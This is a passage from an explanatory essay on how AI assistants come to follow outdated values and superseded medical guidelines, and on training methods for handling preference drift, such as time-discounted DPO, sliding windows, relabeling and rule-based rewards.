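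Claude's answers fitted recent surveys better than the oldest ones, so they were not random. But the models' errors are large compared with the changes in values they are supposed to detect. The values of Singapore, Uruguay and Peru moved by only about 0.13 units per decade, which is less than the average error of any of the four models. A constant bias can also make a model look older or newer than it is. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 placed countries about 0.05 units too close to the traditional end of the first axis. Most countries have been moving away from that end, so this error makes a model look older. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Qwen also placed countries too far toward self-expression, which has the opposite effect.

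The surveys are too far apart for precise dating in any case. The United States took part in 1999, 2006, 2011 and 2017, and India's last two surveys were 11 years apart. If a model described American values exactly as they were in 2013, and those values had changed steadily, the method would date the description to 2011 and give a lag of six years. If the description matched 2015 instead, the method would date it to 2017 and give no lag.

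Sometimes a model's answers don't fit any year well. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) had seven older models, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, simulate answers to yearly surveys of the staff who monitor organizations' computer systems for attacks. They used the surveys from 2017 to 2025, except 2020. The models matched the real answers poorly in every year, and the match was no better for years before their training data ended than for years after. Picking the closest year would still have given each model a date, but that date would have meant very little. A dating study therefore needs to report how well the best year fits and how much better it fits than the years around it.

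Even if the lag is real, we still wouldn't know which stage of training caused it. The models may describe older values because most of the text they learned from is old, or because preference training moved their answers toward the views of particular labelers. Liu and colleagues suggest that text and labelers could also explain why models match recent opinion best, since the labelers are recent and the amount of online text has grown, but they tested neither explanation. Comparing a model's answers before and after preference training could help separate the two influences, but Daryani and colleagues tested only finished models.

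### Describing values and acting on them

The prompts in Daryani and colleagues' study were about other people, which is the study's most important limit for dating an assistant's standard. A model could accurately report that most adults in a country disapprove of divorce and still give a user there neutral advice about getting one. A model with an outdated picture of Japanese values might also follow its developer's newest rules when a Japanese user asks for help. The study measured the lag in models' knowledge of societies, which is only one of the things that shape their answers.

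Liu and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring a model's own views, because in their main comparison they didn't ask it to speak for a particular country. But answers to survey questions about God or democracy are weak evidence about when an assistant should refuse a request or add a warning.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, had 52 models make the choices themselves. In each scenario a driverless car can't avoid an accident, and the model must decide whom it hits. The researchers compared the choices with those of people in an earlier experiment and found that newer versions were not consistently closer to them. The update from Claude 3 Sonnet to 3.5 Sonnet brought the choices closer to people's, while the update from Claude 3 Haiku to 3.5 Haiku moved them further away. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 strongly favored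 sparing people who obeyed the law, but later versions were almost neutral. Since the human choices came from a single experiment, they can't put a date on any model's standard. They do show that a later release doesn't guarantee a closer match to human judgments.

### Superseded medical guidelines

Clinical guidelines make an assistant's standard easier to date, because panels publish their advice on known dates and a question can offer both the old and the new recommendation. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built 721 such questions from successive versions of the same guidelines. Each question describes a patient and offers the current recommendation, the one it replaced, two wrong alternatives and "I don't know".

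| Model | Current advice | Superseded advice | Other or no valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 12.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 19.8% |

When GPT-5 chose one of the two real recommendations, it chose the superseded one about 18% of the time. Newer models may do better. The questions also named the guideline and its year, which patients rarely do, so the figures measure how well a model can recall a particular guideline, not which version it would follow if nobody mentioned a date.

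However, the models did not simply default to the older advice, which they gave less reliably than the new advice when asked for it. When Guan and colleagues changed the year in the question to that of the older guideline, making the older advice the right answer, accuracy fell to between a quarter and just over half of its previous level.

The researchers also tested whether models could date a revision. For guidelines with exactly two versions, they asked the models, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether the guideline then in force supported a given statement. Correct answers would match the old advice until the year of the revision and the new advice from then on. GPT-5's answers followed this pattern in only 3.6% of cases, and in 78% they changed irregularly from year to year.

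Accuracy on current advice was lower for more recently published guidelines, but it declined gradually, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text because other writers have had less time to cite them. If so, a model can lag behind a standard published well before the model's training ended, and the same mechanism could partly explain the lag in descriptions of national values.

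Giving a model the new text helps a great deal but doesn't fully solve the problem. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* describes a test of GPT-4 on five invented hepatitis B patients, for whom the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines recommend different treatment. As judged by seven physicians, GPT-4's advice agreed with the 2024 guidelines 51% of the time without the text and 91% with it.

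Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested this on a much larger scale, with 1,709 revised recommendations. They gave each model the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, then asked for an updated recommendation. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but included every important part of the revision in only 77.9%. For example, an answer might recommend the right new drug but not say which patients should get it. GPT-5 did most of the grading, but two physicians who checked 300 answers from a range of revisions found a similar gap between recognizing a change and applying it in full.

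Tests also go out of date. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on current cancer guidelines. On an existing test, its score rose from 63.1% to 82.1% on liver cancer questions, where the guideline hadn't changed, but fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on lung cancer questions, because the answer key for those followed largely outdated guidelines. On newer lung cancer cases with current answers, its score rose from 44.8% to 58.4%.

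GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.1% and 85.1% on the lung cancer questions when graded against the outdated answer key. Their answers may still have reflected the old advice, or their training data may have included the test. Either way, a developer relying on this test would have preferred a model that gave superseded answers.

### Outdated facts and outdated norms

Guideline tests mix changes in facts with changes in definitions. The Korean Society for the Study of Obesity changed its treatment advice as new drugs became available. Its aim of treating obesity effectively could stay the same while the facts about how to do so changed. Its 2024 guideline also changed the definition of obesity, much as Sepsis-3 changed the Sepsis-2 definition of sepsis. Diagnosis now requires a waist measurement or another measure of body fat in addition to body mass index (BMI), so a muscular person with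 a high BMI and a narrow waist no longer qualifies, although their body has not changed.

Guan and colleagues don't report separate results for norms and facts, so their figures can't show whether models keep old norms longer than old facts. Zeng and colleagues provide some evidence, because they sorted their revisions into 12 types. Qwen3-4B gave outdated advice in 10.7% of cases where a panel had changed how strongly it recommended something, in about 10% where the panel had changed which patients the advice applied to, and in 3.0% where it had added a new recommendation.

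Changes in strength and scope are arguably closer to changes of norm, since they involve weighing benefits against risks, but panels often make them because of new trial results. Changes of threshold, which most resemble a redefined diagnosis, were not among the types that stood out after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The results therefore suggest that modifying old advice is harder for a model than adding new advice, whether a fact or a norm prompted the change.

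### A flipped-answer test

A more direct way to date an assistant's conduct would be to use prompts whose approved answer changed on a known date. The shoplifting question is one example, because OpenAI's preferred style of refusal changed in September 2025. No published study appears to have dated a general assistant this way. A researcher could do it as follows:

1. Collect several dozen prompts for each of several dated rule changes. For each prompt, write down what the old rule and the new rule require. Leave out cases where the two rules allow the same answer.
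2. Put the prompts to the assistant as an ordinary user would, without mentioning a date or a rule, and repeat each one several times.
3. Have people who don't know which rule is newer decide which one each answer follows.
4. Do the same with a model whose training ended before any of the changes, and compare the results.

The older model is necessary because a model can give the new answer without having learned the new rule. GPT-4's advice on hepatitis B agreed with the 2024 guidelines about half the time only days after they appeared, before it could have learned them. In the invented results below, each figure comes from 50 prompts.

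| Date of rule change | Older model follows new rule | Tested assistant follows new rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 30% | 92% | 62 points |
| Mid-2024 | 36% | 88% | 52 points |
| Early 2025 | 26% | 46% | 20 points |
| Late 2025 | 40% | 42% | 2 points |

The assistant's standard reflects the changes of 2023 and 2024 but not the one from late 2025. The difference for early 2025 is about two standard errors, so the standard may partly reflect that change. The assistant's standard on these topics would date from between mid-2024 and early 2025, whatever its release date.

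The test should include rule changes that favor different kinds of answers. If every new rule favored fuller answers, an assistant that always wrote at length would look up to date without having learned any of them. The test also needs prompts whose approved answer never changed, to show whether the two models differ for some other reason, such as general ability. It should separate changes in facts from changes in norms, since a search tool helps mainly with facts.

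A developer with access to earlier stages of a model could use the same prompts to find the source of an outdated answer. A model may not respond to requests consistently before preference training, but the developer can still compare the probabilities it gives to the old and new answers. If the preference for the old answer appears only after preference training, the judgments used in that training are the likely cause. If it was there from the start, the developer should look first at the text the model learned from.

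Applying the test to one topic at a time would probably give several dates for the same assistant. Its refusals might follow a rule from 2025 while its advice on diagnosing obesity follows one from 2022, so an average date would be wrong for both.

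## Can training give old judgments less weight?

A developer whose data mix old and new standards can keep every judgment but give older ones less weight. Son and colleagues added this weighting to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant directly on recorded choices. They presented their method, non-stationary DPO, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. It requires the date of each judgment and one extra number, a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that sets how fast a judgment's weight falls with age.

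### How the discount works

Son and colleagues let an answer's reward depend on the time t at which a labeler makes the choice:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

They count time in steps, which could be days, weeks or months. The present is step T, and the newest judgments date from step T − 1. The developer wants the reward at T, because that is when people will use the assistant, but all its judgments come from earlier steps. The method doesn't try to reconstruct how the reward changed along the way. It fits one present-day reward to all the judgments and multiplies each judgment's contribution to the loss by γ^(T−t−1):

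loss = sum of −γ^(T−t−1) × log σ(r(winner, T) − r(loser, T))

The exponent is how many steps older a judgment is than the newest ones. If γ is 0.95, the newest judgments have a weight of 1, those one step older have 0.95, and those two steps older have about 0.90. If γ were 1, every judgment would have full weight and the method would be ordinary DPO. The assistant's own probabilities stand in for the reward, as in ordinary DPO. A developer could also use the weighted loss to train a separate reward model, but the experiments cover only the direct version.

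The discount multiplies each judgment's pull on the reward difference by the judgment's weight. The pull also depends on how badly the model predicts the judgment, so an old judgment can still have a stronger pull than a new one. If an old judgment has a weight of 0.5 and the model gives the opposite choice a 90% probability, its pull is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A new judgment with a weight of 1 that the model already predicts with 80% probability has a pull of only 0.2.

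### The rice answers with a discount

In the earlier example about cooked rice, 800 old judgments mostly favored the cautious answer A, and 200 recent ones mostly favored the short answer B. Suppose the old judgments are all 50 steps older than the recent ones and γ is 0.95. A judgment's weight then halves every 13.5 steps, and each old judgment has a weight of 0.95^50, or about 0.077.

The 640 old choices of A now count as 49, and the 160 old choices of B count as 12. Adding the recent judgments brings the totals to 89 for A and 172 for B. A's share falls from 68% to about 34%, and the best-fitting reward difference goes from +0.75 to −0.66, so B now has the higher reward. With β at 0.1, as before, the best assistant under the training objective now gives B about 700 times as often as A.

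The old judgments still have some influence, since the recent ones alone would put the difference at −1.39. The flip happens only if an old judgment's weight is below 0.25, which at this γ means it is at least 27 steps older than the recent ones.

Judgments usually arrive continuously. Suppose a developer has 1,000 judgments spread evenly over 100 steps, and labelers chose A 80% of the time before a change and 20% after it. The reward model switches to B once the judgments made after the change outweigh those made before it. The table shows how long this takes for several discount factors. If the standard hasn't changed, discounting makes the estimate less precise. The last column shows how many equally weighted judgments would give the same precision.

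| γ | Half-life in steps | Steps after the change until the verdict flips | Equivalent number of judgments if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | none | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 38 | 924 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 13 | 385 |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 7 | 190 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 30 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the model catches up with the change about four times as fast as it would without a discount, but the developer loses the benefit of more than 600 judgments. With a γ of 0.5, the model follows each new step almost immediately, but so little data remains that ordinary disagreement among labelers could reverse the result.

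The length of a step matters as much as γ. A γ of 0.95 halves a judgment's weight in about three months if each step is a week, but takes more than a year if each step is a month.

### Choosing the discount factor

Son and colleagues derive a recommended γ from how much preferences have changed. They describe preferences as a list of d numbers, each of which is the weight that people give to some feature of an answer, such as its length or its number of warnings. The variation budget, B, is an upper limit on the total distance these numbers moved over the whole record, found by adding up the distance from each step to the next. If the weight on warnings falls from 2 to 1 and nothing else changes, that uses one unit of the budget, whether the fall took a day or a year. The method therefore needs no assumption about whether change was sudden or gradual, only about how much there was. The formula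 is

γ = 1 − (B / (dT))^(1/2)

where T is the number of time steps. With 16 features, 100 steps and a variation budget of 4, B / (dT) is 4 / 1,600, or 0.0025. Its square root is 0.05, so γ is 0.95. A budget of 16 would give a γ of 0.90 and a budget of 1 would give 0.975. More features also bring γ closer to 1, because a developer needs more data to estimate more numbers and can't afford to discount as much.

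The formula balances two kinds of error. The researchers call one the learning error, which arises because any set of judgments is a limited and noisy sample. The other is the tracking error, which arises because preferences have changed since the judgments were made. Forgetting old judgments faster reduces the tracking error but leaves less data to average out the noise.

With the recommended γ, the researchers prove a limit on the expected regret, which is the average reward, by present standards, that people lose by using the trained assistant instead of the best possible one. Apart from constants and logarithmic terms, the limit is

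d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of judgments. Four times as much drift doubles the limit, and it takes 16 times as many judgments to halve it again. When preferences don't change, standard methods can halve their limit with only four times as many.

More data may not strengthen the guarantee if labelers' tastes keep changing. The proof requires a similar number of judgments at every step, so having 16 times as many means keeping a record 16 times as long, with no more total drift. If tastes change at a steady rate, the total drift, B, grows as fast as the number of judgments, n, and the limit rises as the data accumulate. The limit falls only if B grows more slowly than the square root of n. The proof also covers only models that learn new weights for a fixed set of features, while training a language model usually changes the features as well.

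A more practical problem with the formula is that the developer has to know B in advance. Anchor comparisons can show how far the verdicts have moved, but B measures movement in a model's internal weights, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other. A developer could instead set aside some of its newest judgments, train a model with each of several values of γ, and keep the value whose model best predicts those judgments.

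A rough value of γ may be good enough if the change is not too recent. In a small simulation with eight weights and 100 steps, Son and colleagues moved the preferences from one set of weights to another during the middle third of the period. The total movement was about 3.1, for which the formula gives a γ of about 0.94. Every value they tried from 0.5 to 0.97 gave correct predictions for more than 80% of present-day preferences. But the new preferences had been in place for the last 34 steps, long enough for even a slow discount to take effect.

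### Tests on a language model

The main experiments used Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat assistant. Each dataset covered 100 time steps, and the researchers tested the trained model on preferences from step 101. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the model's implied reward was higher for the preferred answer.

The researchers built one dataset from survey questions on global issues to imitate a gradual change in public opinion. The preferences matched American opinion for the first third of the steps, then shifted step by step to the opinion of Germany, Japan or Brazil and stayed there for the final third. Non-stationary DPO reached more than 60% accuracy on new questions, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. The researchers had kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points, so opinion on a typical question would change less than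 it did here.

Another dataset imitated a sudden change by replacing the labelers with two existing reward models, PairRM and ArmoRM. PairRM judged all the pairs up to a certain step, and ArmoRM judged the rest. The researchers varied when the switch happened and the share of training pairs on which the two models disagreed. When the switch was recent and the disagreement large, the discount improved accuracy by as much as 20 points. With a switch at step 81, for example, judgments under the new standard make up 20% of the data, but a γ of 0.95 gives them about 65% of the total weight.

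However, ordinary DPO did equally well on this dataset when the two reward models disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer. Few real changes of standard are likely to reverse that many verdicts. If labelers grow tired of warnings, for example, most of their comparisons of poems or computer code will stay the same. In such cases, overall accuracy might show no benefit from discounting old judgments, even if the discount corrected the model's behavior on the few topics where verdicts had changed.

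The standard for judging answers in the last dataset switched from helpfulness to safety, much as the InstructGPT researchers changed their priorities between training and testing. Non-stationary DPO did better than ordinary DPO after a sudden switch, and its lead was larger when the switch was more recent. It was also more than 10 points better when the change was gradual.

For the sudden switches in this dataset, though, the researchers set γ using the date of the change, which they knew because they had created it. Their formula was 1 − log(100) / (100 − c), where c is the step at which the standard changed. If c is 80, for example, γ is about 0.77. Whatever the date, the formula gives every judgment made under the old standard a weight below 1%. These results show that it helps to nearly discard outdated judgments when one knows which they are, but a developer would first have to find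 the date of the change.

The researchers also trained on data whose standard never changed, and non-stationary DPO matched ordinary DPO. They conclude that a developer can use the discount safely without knowing whether preferences have drifted. Its safety probably depends on having plenty of data. The experiments on this dataset used 10,000 training pairs, which with a γ of 0.95 would still carry as much weight as about 3,900 undiscounted pairs. A topic with only 50 judgments would be left with the equivalent of 19.

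All the drift in these experiments was artificial. Reward models and survey averages supplied the preferences, so none of the drift came from people changing their minds or from new or tired labelers.

### Adding the date to the prompt

Son and colleagues tested an alternative to giving old judgments less weight, which was to tell the model when each judgment was made. They added the time step to every prompt and trained with ordinary DPO, but this did no better than leaving the time out. With the time step, a model could in principle have learned that the cautious answer won at step 10 and the short one at step 90, and applied the later pattern at step 101.

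They don't establish why it failed. A bare step number may have been too weak a clue, since a language model's training text contains a great deal about 2026 and nothing about step 101. But real dates may not help much. The study that located models on a map of national values found that naming the year of a country's latest survey hardly improved the models' answers.

*HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well models follow a user's changing preferences over a long history, found a similar weakness on a smaller scale. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When a model answered wrongly, it picked the old preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random errors. The difference is small, but every model was above 25%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered only 52.8% of the questions correctly,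 so newer models may do much better.

A related idea is to put some recent choices in a reward model's prompt so that it can infer the current standard without retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that simple choices between two answers don't contain enough information for this. It proposes also recording how long people take to decide, which can indicate how strongly they prefer one answer. The paper proves that a model given these response times can recover preferences it did not encounter in training. Few older preference records are likely to include usable timings.

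The usual penalty that keeps an assistant close to its starting model can't solve the problem either. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how far the assistant can move to pursue an outdated reward but doesn't correct the reward.

### Sliding windows

A sliding window is a cruder way to discount old judgments. It gives full weight to judgments from the last w steps and none to older ones. The table shows several treatments applied to the 800 old and 200 recent judgments about rice.

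| Treatment | Share for A | Best-fitting reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | 68% | +0.75 |
| Discount, with a weight of 0.077 for old judgments | 34% | −0.66 |
| Window containing only the 200 recent judgments | 20% | −1.39 |
| Window that also contains 200 old judgments | 50% | 0 |

A window that begins exactly at the change works best because it excludes all judgments made under the old standard. A longer window includes some of those judgments at full weight, while a shorter one discards useful recent judgments. If the window held only 20 of the recent judgments, for example, the standard error of A's share would rise from about 3 percentage points to 9.

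Son and colleagues compared the two methods in their small simulation. The ideal window was 33 steps, which covered only the period after preferences had settled. With that window, the model eventually did as well as it did with the discount, but it needed more training. A window of 10 steps slowed training further, and windows long enough to include the period of change reduced accuracy. The discount was less sensitive to its setting, partly because it never removes a judgment entirely.

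Other weighting schemes fall between these two. *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) estimates preferences at any chosen date by giving the most weight to comparisons made close to it, whether earlier or later. A setting called the bandwidth determines how quickly the weight falls with distance from that date. The method is useful for reconstructing what people preferred at a past date, such as March 2024, but a developer training for the present has no later judgments to use.

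Each of these methods has a setting that must suit the speed of change. *DARLING* (2026) identifies this as the general weakness of discounts and sliding windows, because that speed is usually unknown.

### When old judgments are still good

In at least one commercial project, keeping all the old judgments at full weight worked well. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat service in which users create AI characters. Its developers collected preference data in dated batches from September to December 2024. After each batch, they trained a new reward model on all the judgments collected so far. The table shows how often each reward model predicted the labelers' choices in conversations they read but did not take part in.

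| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's accuracy fell by 15 points on the very next batch. The new batches apparently added different cases without contradicting the old ones, which would make this mainly an input shift. If later labelers had reversed many of the earlier verdicts, training on their judgments should have made the reward model worse at predicting the September choices. Instead, its accuracy on those choices rose slightly, from 72.5% to 74.2%. A developer who took the initial drop as a sign that the labelers' standard had changed, and so discounted the older batches, would have lost useful data.

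The developers attribute the result to keeping their labeling guidelines consistent. This is plausible but untested, since they had no comparison group with changing guidelines. The data also span only about three months. And because each batch contained different conversations, the reward model could have fitted some contradictory preferences by distinguishing the batches. Still, the result contrasts with the sepsis simulation, where mixing labels from two definitions mostly made the model worse.

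*LifeAlign* (2025) goes further than keeping old judgments at full weight. It assumes that a model should retain what it learned from earlier preferences, and it combines a memory of them with a training method that protects existing behavior while the model learns new preferences. This protection prevents the model from forgetting good behavior when a new batch of preferences covers new subjects, but it could preserve outdated judgments when the new batch contradicts the old one. A developer therefore needs to know whether the standard has changed before choosing between protecting old judgments and discounting them.

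The reason people's answers changed also matters. Keswani and colleagues consider reweighting suitable for legitimate changes of view, and training methods that tolerate random errors suitable for inconsistent answers. Giving older judgments less weight assumes that newer ones are better. If labelers give simpler answers late in a project because they are tired, this method gives those answers the most weight.

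### One discount for every topic

Standards rarely change on every topic at once. When a later version of the model in *CharacterFlywheel* overused emojis, the developers adjusted their labeling guidelines and the mix of training data. Old judgments that rewarded emojis may have become outdated, but judgments about needless refusals probably hadn't. A single γ would have reduced the weight of both kinds of judgment.

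Discounting all judgments at the same rate can do the most damage to rules that rarely change and that labelers seldom revisit. Suppose a developer has 500 judgments that an assistant should refuse to explain how to poison someone, all made 50 steps ago. With a γ of 0.95, they count as about 38. Because a model uses the same parameters for many topics, 38 may be too few to preserve this exception if thousands of recent judgments favor fewer refusals in general. If the model learned each topic separately, the discount would do no harm, because reducing 500 consistent judgments by the same factor leaves the preferred answer unchanged.

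A developer could instead set a separate γ for each topic, though no published study appears to have tested this on a language model. With 16 features and 100 steps, the formula gives a γ of 0.95 and a half-life of 13.5 steps for a topic on which preferences moved by 4 units. For a topic on which they moved by 0.25 units, it gives a γ of 0.9875 and a half-life of 55 steps. Topics whose anchor comparisons have stayed the same could have no discount.

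The drawback is that the developer has to estimate each topic's drift from far fewer judgments and decide what counts as a topic. Labelers may have tired of warnings about food but still want them about medicines, and a category called "health and safety" would combine the two. *Beyond Static Models* raises the same problem for cultures, noting that one global average is inadequate when their values differ.

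*PEARL* (2026) is a method designed for cases where only some users' preferences change, which can also happen. In one simulation, three-quarters of the users gradually reversed their preferences over three rounds and then kept the new ones. The method tried more options while preferences were changing, overtook a simpler "greedy" method in the fourth round, and ended 3.6 points ahead. This suggests that collecting informative new feedback during a change can improve later results, though the drift was again artificial.

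### Forgetting only after a detected break

Another approach leaves all the weights at 1 until there is evidence of a change, then starts again using only the judgments made since. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) develops this for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees the payoff only of the one it chose. The method combines an ordinary learning algorithm with a change detector and doesn't require advance knowledge of the amount of drift. It also makes the learner occasionally try every option, because otherwise it would miss improvements in options that had done badly. Anchor comparisons serve the same purpose in preference data by repeating pairs whose verdict seems settled.

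A restart works best after a sudden, large change. In the example with 1,000 judgments spread over 100 steps, suppose the standard changed 20 steps ago. A discount of 0.95 lowers A's share to about 41%, which is enough to reverse the verdict but still well above the 20% that labelers now give. A restart at the right date gives 20% and keeps all 200 of the recent judgments at full weight. If the standard doesn't change again, those judgments and any new ones keep their full weight as the data accumulates.

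Mistakes do more harm with a restart. If a false alarm led the developer to discard everything but the last 10 steps, only 100 of the 1,000 judgments would remain, and the standard error of a share near 75% would triple from 1.4 to 4.3 points. A detector can also miss a slow decline with no clear starting date, and then the outdated judgments keep their full weight. A discount handles gradual change better because it doesn't require a date.

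A developer could combine the two methods by sharply reducing the weight of earlier judgments on a topic after a confirmed break, applying a mild discount on topics where anchor results show a slow trend, and leaving the other topics alone. This would have corrected the verdict on rice without weakening the rule about poison.

No choice of weights helps until labelers have made some judgments under the new standard. On the day a company changes a rule, all of its judgments predate the change. Discounting judgments by age then only gives more weight to the most recent of these, and discarding all the old ones leaves nothing to train on.

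## When should old judgments be relabeled, or replaced by a written rule?

A developer can use a new rule before labelers have made any judgments under it. People can relabel old examples according to the rule, a model can relabel them faster, or the assistant can read the rule while it answers.

Only some revisions call for relabeling old judgments. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) distinguishes updates, which clarify labeling guidelines and leave old labels valid, from modifications, which contradict earlier guidance and invalidate some labels. It recommends recording the date when each one takes effect, so that a project can find the labels that need correcting. A small project can find and correct them by hand. For *The Causal News Corpus* (2022), a collection of news sentences labeled for cause and effect, a curator picked out the old examples that a major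 change in the guidelines might affect. The labelers discussed these and changed 33 labels.

### Judging old pairs again

A company with a large preference dataset can't discuss every example. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) warn that human safety data can become outdated as a developer's guidelines change, and that relabeling is slow and expensive.

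A developer can reduce the cost of relabeling by rejudging only the pairs whose verdicts the new rule is likely to reverse. Suppose the rule reverses 5% of the verdicts in a dataset of 100,000 pairs, or 5,000. If a filter finds 90% of those, 4,500 go to labelers and 500 keep their outdated verdicts. If it also flags a tenth of the 95,000 pairs whose verdicts haven't changed, labelers have 14,000 pairs to judge. At three minutes a pair, that takes 700 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for the whole dataset. A broader filter would miss fewer outdated verdicts but give labelers more pairs to judge.

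| Filter | Affected pairs found | Unaffected pairs flagged | Pairs to judge again | Outdated pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 70% | 2% | 5,400 | 1,500 |
| Medium | 90% | 10% | 14,000 | 500 |
| Broad | 99% | 40% | 42,950 | 50 |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100,000 | 0 |

The harm done by the 500 remaining pairs depends on how they are distributed. If they are scattered among the 4,500 corrected ones, the reward model will learn the new verdict, because 90% of the labels on the topic follow the new rule, but if they are all of one kind, it will learn the old verdict for that kind. For example, a filter that searches for "steal" and "shoplift" would miss requests about getting through a ticket barrier without paying, and every label on those requests would still favor the five-word refusal. The developer can look for such gaps by checking a random sample of the pairs that the filter passed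 over. With 500 outdated pairs among 86,000, a sample of 1,000 would contain about six.

Labelers also make mistakes. If they apply the new rule correctly 90% of the time, 450 of the 4,500 affected pairs will keep the old verdict, almost as many as the filter missed. Taking the majority vote of three labelers would reduce this to about 126 but triple the work.

The filter could be a language model that reads the old rule, the new rule and each pair, and estimates whether the verdict would change. The reward model's own uncertainty is a poorer guide, because a model trained on old labels may be most confident about the verdicts that have gone out of date. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models from a large pool of existing preference data, sends people pairs that resemble those on which the reward model makes errors or has low confidence. The Skywork team compared its reward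 model with labels from people who followed a strict protocol. After a change of standard, the method would work only if the developer counted errors against judgments made under the new standard.

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarizes a Google method that calls for similar caution. A language model labels a large pool of examples, a program finds those where the two classes overlap, and experts label only these. Google reports that this can cut the training data needed by a factor of up to 10,000. After the rule changes, however, the outdated labels lie between the old boundary and the new one. If the labeling model still applies the old rule, the experts will label examples near the old boundary instead of the new one.

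Some training methods look for bad labels without a written rule. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how likely each label is to be right and gives less weight to suspicious ones. In one case, the instructions called for a single number, but the preferred answer continued with a long series of unrelated problems. The method's confidence in that label was about 4%. This approach suits careless labels because they conflict with the rest of the data. After a definition shift, however, the recent labels may be the ones that conflict. In the rice example, they mostly belonged to the 32% minority, so a method of this kind could discard the current standard as noise.

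Developers can reduce the work of the next revision by recording which judgments depend on policy. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety classifier with a "Controversial" label for inputs that one reasonable policy would allow and another would not. Counting all of these inputs as unsafe brought the classifier closer to the stricter policy behind one public test set. A developer with such labels could move to a stricter rule without rejudging the examples, if the new rule differs only in strictness.

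Even after perfect relabeling, the pairs still compare answers that earlier models wrote. Lambert says one of the two main challenges of preference data is the need for answers from the model being trained.

### Letting a model apply the new rule

A language model can use the new rule to relabel all 100,000 pairs itself. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, for example, a model judges answers against written principles, and the developer trains on those judgments together with human data. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful.

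*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) tested more specific rules on HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons from Anthropic. For each pair of responses, the method selected the five most important safety rules and used them to produce a new label. Reward models trained on the new labels mostly did better on the RewardBench benchmark than those trained on the original human labels. This shows that rules can usefully relabel a real dataset, but not that they can bring it up to date, because RewardBench's answers are fixed and reflect their own standard.

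Mu and colleagues leave the old labels alone and add the rules to the reward. They split a policy into simple statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticizes the user. A grader, which is another language model, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The assistant then trains on

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is usually one of these probabilities and each w is its weight. The researchers fitted the weights to artificial answers that they could rank by the rules.

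In the earlier shoplifting example, the pooled judgments put the curt refusal ahead by 0.20. Suppose the developer adds the statement "the answer offers lawful help", with a weight of 1. The grader estimates a 5% probability that the statement is true of the curt refusal and a 95% probability that it is true of the fuller answer. This shifts the comparison by 0.90 toward the fuller answer, which now leads by 0.70 without any relabeling.

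The researchers labeled only 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, their method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety judgments, mainly because it led to fewer needless refusals. The method depends heavily on the grader, though. The smallest grader model they tried judged 44% of the statements correctly, and the largest 94%.

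### When the judging model fills the gaps

A judging model may fall back on the old standard when the new rule doesn't settle a case. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) studied rubrics (lists of grading criteria) that define qualities such as safety and brevity without ranking their importance. Six open-weight models, working without extended reasoning, handled all the control cases, in which one answer was clearly better or the two were equal. In 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, individual models picked winners unsupported by the rubric between 9% and 81% of the time. Of these unsupported choices, 577 stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. In all 577, the model had chosen the answer that won on more criteria, although the test prohibited that method. Better reasoning helped models follow the rules but couldn't supply a priority missing from the rubric.

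*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a study of a Thai bar exam in which the grading regulation left a point open. Of 26 models, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority view of three examiners, and none reproduced the minority view, although it was defensible. This is a problem when a standard is still gaining acceptance, because most of the text a model judge was trained on will favor the older view.

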